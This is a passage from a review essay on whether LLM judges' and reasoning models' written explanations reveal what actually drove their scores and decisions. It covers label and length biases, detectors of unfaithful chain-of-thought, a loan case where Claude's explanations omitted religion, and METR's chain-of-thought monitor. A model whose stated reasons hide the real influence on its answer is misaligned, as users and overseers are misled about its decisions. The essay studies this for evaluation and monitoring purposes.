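### Fixing the evidence before the verdict

Tapwal and colleagues also measured choices, but tested a remedy that uses scores. Five small open-weight judges compared pairs of summaries under five conditions:

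- Blind: no labels.
- True: one label says that a language model wrote the summary, and the other says that an older extraction program did.
- Flipped: the same labels, switched.
- Placebo: a badge that sounds credible but carries no information.
- Late reveal: the judge first chooses with flipped labels, then sees the true ones and chooses again.

In most of the experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so a label could indicate little real difference between them.

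After the late reveal, judges given an ordinary prompt changed their choice in 76% to 85% of cases. The rate was 5% to 22% with the remedy mentioned earlier, in which the judge scores only from its own notes and quotations. Here the notes covered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, and scores from 0 to 5 on each criterion decided the ranking. None of the five conditions repeated the question without changing the labels, so some choices may have changed because the judges were asked twice.

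The other evidence that the judges followed the labels is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues measured what share of the movement away from the blind choices went towards the summary the label favoured. With ordinary prompts, the share was 100% for all five judges under true labels and almost zero under flipped ones. Judges following the labels should have moved towards the other summary when the labels were flipped, but these judges seem to have moved towards the same summary either way. A share of 100% can also come from a very small movement.

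The measure of whether explanations echoed the label has a similar problem. It runs from 0 to 1, and the highest result, about 0.43 for Mistral-7B, is below the 0.5 that explanations would score if they leaned equally often towards each label. The study therefore shows that the judges' choices were unstable, but not that their explanations adapted to the labels.

The remedy is most useful for cues that a researcher can't delete. Length is harder to remove than a source label, which a researcher can leave out of the prompt, although in this procedure the label was still there while the judge wrote its notes. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, choices moved towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points with an ordinary prompt and by at most 2 points with the remedy. When they told the judge to consider the same four criteria without fixing its notes first, the shift was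 9 to 14 points, larger than with the ordinary prompt.

### Cues that move numerical scores

Kapetanovic and colleagues come closest to a cue test on scores. In their experiment with random prior scores, each reply contained a score and a written reason. They mainly report how much the scores shifted, but the same design could measure acknowledgement by counting the reasons that mention the prior score.

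*Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) found that supplying a score to the model changed its written reviews of research as well as its final scores, most clearly when its original score had been too low. When the original score was too high, the model was more likely to keep that score if the review retained its strong praise. A supplied score can therefore affect the final score through reasons that are entirely about the research, and a reader who sees only those reasons can't tell whether the supplied score influenced them.

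To test this with two-step prompting, a researcher could include the professor's opinion only in the first prompt, then ask for the score in a new conversation containing just the essay and the explanation. If the score still rises, the opinion must have affected it through the explanation, whether or not the explanation mentions the professor. Including the opinion only in the second prompt would measure its direct effect on the score.

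### Can a reader tell from the text?

A user usually has one explanation and no second run to compare it with. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether unfaithful reasoning can be detected from a single explanation. Two experts read about 1,200 explanations by four models and labelled about a third of them unfaithful, either because the reasoning seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance or because its steps didn't connect. The researchers then compared 11 automatic detection methods with the experts' labels.

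They reported F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged explanations that are unfaithful) and recall $R$ (the share of unfaithful explanations that get flagged):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best way to detect unfaithful explanations was generally to have a language model read the whole explanation. Averaged over the four subjects, this method's F1 was 74% for explanations by Llama 3.1 8B and 71% for Qwen2.5 7B, but 57% for GPT-4o-mini and 47% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shen and colleagues conclude that stronger models write more convincing but misleading explanations. However, some of the drop may occur because F1 tends to fall when unfaithful explanations are rarer. For example, flagging every explanation gives an F1 of 50% if a third are unfaithful and 33% if a fifth are.

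The experts' labels are a bigger problem for detecting hidden cues, because the experts judged only the text and would probably have accepted a coherent explanation that left out a decisive cue. A high F1 shows that a detector agrees with these labels, which may be wrong in such cases. Editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed often gave results that conflicted with the labels, but either the tests or the labels could be wrong.

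In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) avoided this problem by creating the flaws themselves. They took 450 correct mathematical solutions and replaced one step in each with a plausible but illogical version. Three judge models then checked either that step, given the steps before it, or the whole solution. The table shows how often they reported an error.

| Judge | Altered step | Correct step | Altered solution | Correct solution |
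|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

The judges were good at checking one step but reported errors in about half of the correct solutions. Even o4-mini, the best at locating the error, found the exact step in only 68% of the altered solutions.

The judges were also poor at noticing missing steps. After the researchers deleted 70% of the steps from the middle part of each solution, the judges still gave the reasoning about 3 out of 4 for completeness. An essay explanation that omits the professor doesn't even leave the gap that a missing mathematical step does, because the remaining reasons can make sense on their own.

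### What an omission shows

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against treating written reasoning as an account of how a model reached its answer, and estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers using chain-of-thought do this. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replies that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

The reply is partly right, because an explanation can omit something without being false. If an essay would have received a 4 for its clear argument and the professor's opinion raised it to a 5, an explanation that cites only the clear argument is true and covers most of what produced the score. It is incomplete, as nearly all explanations are, but it would mislead a student who wanted to know why the essay got a 5 rather than a 4.

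Comparing the explanations from the two runs can show that the model cited a reason that can't account for the change in its answer, which is worse than leaving out the real one. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Claude Sonnet 4 considered two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other, saying that good credit outweighed the same debts. Neither explanation mentioned religion. The debts were identical, so they can't explain why the decisions differed.

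Arcuschin and colleagues also address the objection that planted cues are unlike ordinary evidence. A note about a stolen answer key is strange enough that a model may ignore it or treat it as a test. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes Anthropic's reports that Claude Opus 4 used such clues much less often than earlier models did, but argues that the tests are still mostly usable. Arcuschin's team instead asked seven models for yes/no decisions on job, loan and university applications, and changed ordinary details such as names, religion and language skills. They counted an influence as unmentioned if the models cited it in at most 30% of the explanations the team checked.

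Unmentioned influences appeared in all seven models, usually with an effect of 3 to 5 percentage points in the hiring test. But the models did cite many of the details. Spanish ability raised QwQ-32B's rate of offering interviews by 4 points, and the model usually didn't cite it. The other six models cited it too often for it to count as unmentioned.

When Claude's decision flips and its explanation doesn't mention religion, the flip may have happened by chance. In the loan test, a sentence about a minority religion raised Claude's approval rate by 3.7 points over 2,500 applications, and Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. The reported significance level implies about 350 flips, of which roughly 220 favoured the minority religion and 130 went the other way. If the 130 were chance, about as many of the 220 probably were too, which leaves about 90 flips caused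 by religion. The 12.4% corresponds to about 43 cases, so Claude could have acknowledged religion in almost half of the flips that religion caused. The true rate may be far lower, but 12.4% isn't a reliable estimate of it.

Explanations can still omit ordinary evidence that matters a great deal. The explanations of customers' behaviour described earlier rarely mentioned the strongest predictor, which was a plain fact in the prompt and not a planted cue.

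### When a task needs written steps

A more optimistic argument is that models will show their work when they can't do the task without it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tested this with mathematics problems that the models had got wrong in all ten attempts. METR, which evaluates AI models, then gave the models a clue to each answer, so a correct answer showed that the model had used the clue. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely.

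METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and measured how much probability each model gave to a clue's answer when it couldn't write any reasoning. METR counted a clue as needing written steps if that probability was 1% or less. In 21,272 runs with such clues, it found only three in which the model may have neither mentioned the clue nor shown the main steps of working it out.

That standard is looser than the usual cue test, which requires the model to mention the clue. The models often failed the stricter test even when the clue was complex. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably. Without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time.

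METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem and the model's reasoning, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had solved the problem or used a clue. The o3 detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It caught about 99% even when the clues were simple enough for the models to understand without written steps.

Neither result carries over easily to ratings. The usual rating cues, such as a professor's opinion or an earlier score, are as easy to understand as METR's simplest clues. A model can also rate without writing out any steps, and Kapetanovic and colleagues found that an earlier score moved ratings without any request for step-by-step analysis. A model that can use a cue without writing about it may leave it out of its explanation.

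The detector's success may also depend on the kind of task. If a model fails to solve a hard problem but still produces the right number, the missing work is suspicious. An essay score leaves no such gap, because the model can write a plausible paragraph for a 3, a 4 or a 5. To test this, a researcher could collect explanations from runs with and without the professor's opinion, remove any direct mention of the professor, and have a detector identify which runs had the cue. If the detector does no better than guessing, the explanations contain no trace that it can use.

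METR's argument should apply better to ratings that require work, such as checking a long proof or adding up many deductions. If a rubric takes off half a point for every unsupported claim, a model may need to list the claims to count them, and a reader can check the list. But the professor's opinion could influence whether the model counts a borderline claim as supported. The list and the arithmetic would then look correct, even though the explanation didn't mention the opinion's effect on the score.
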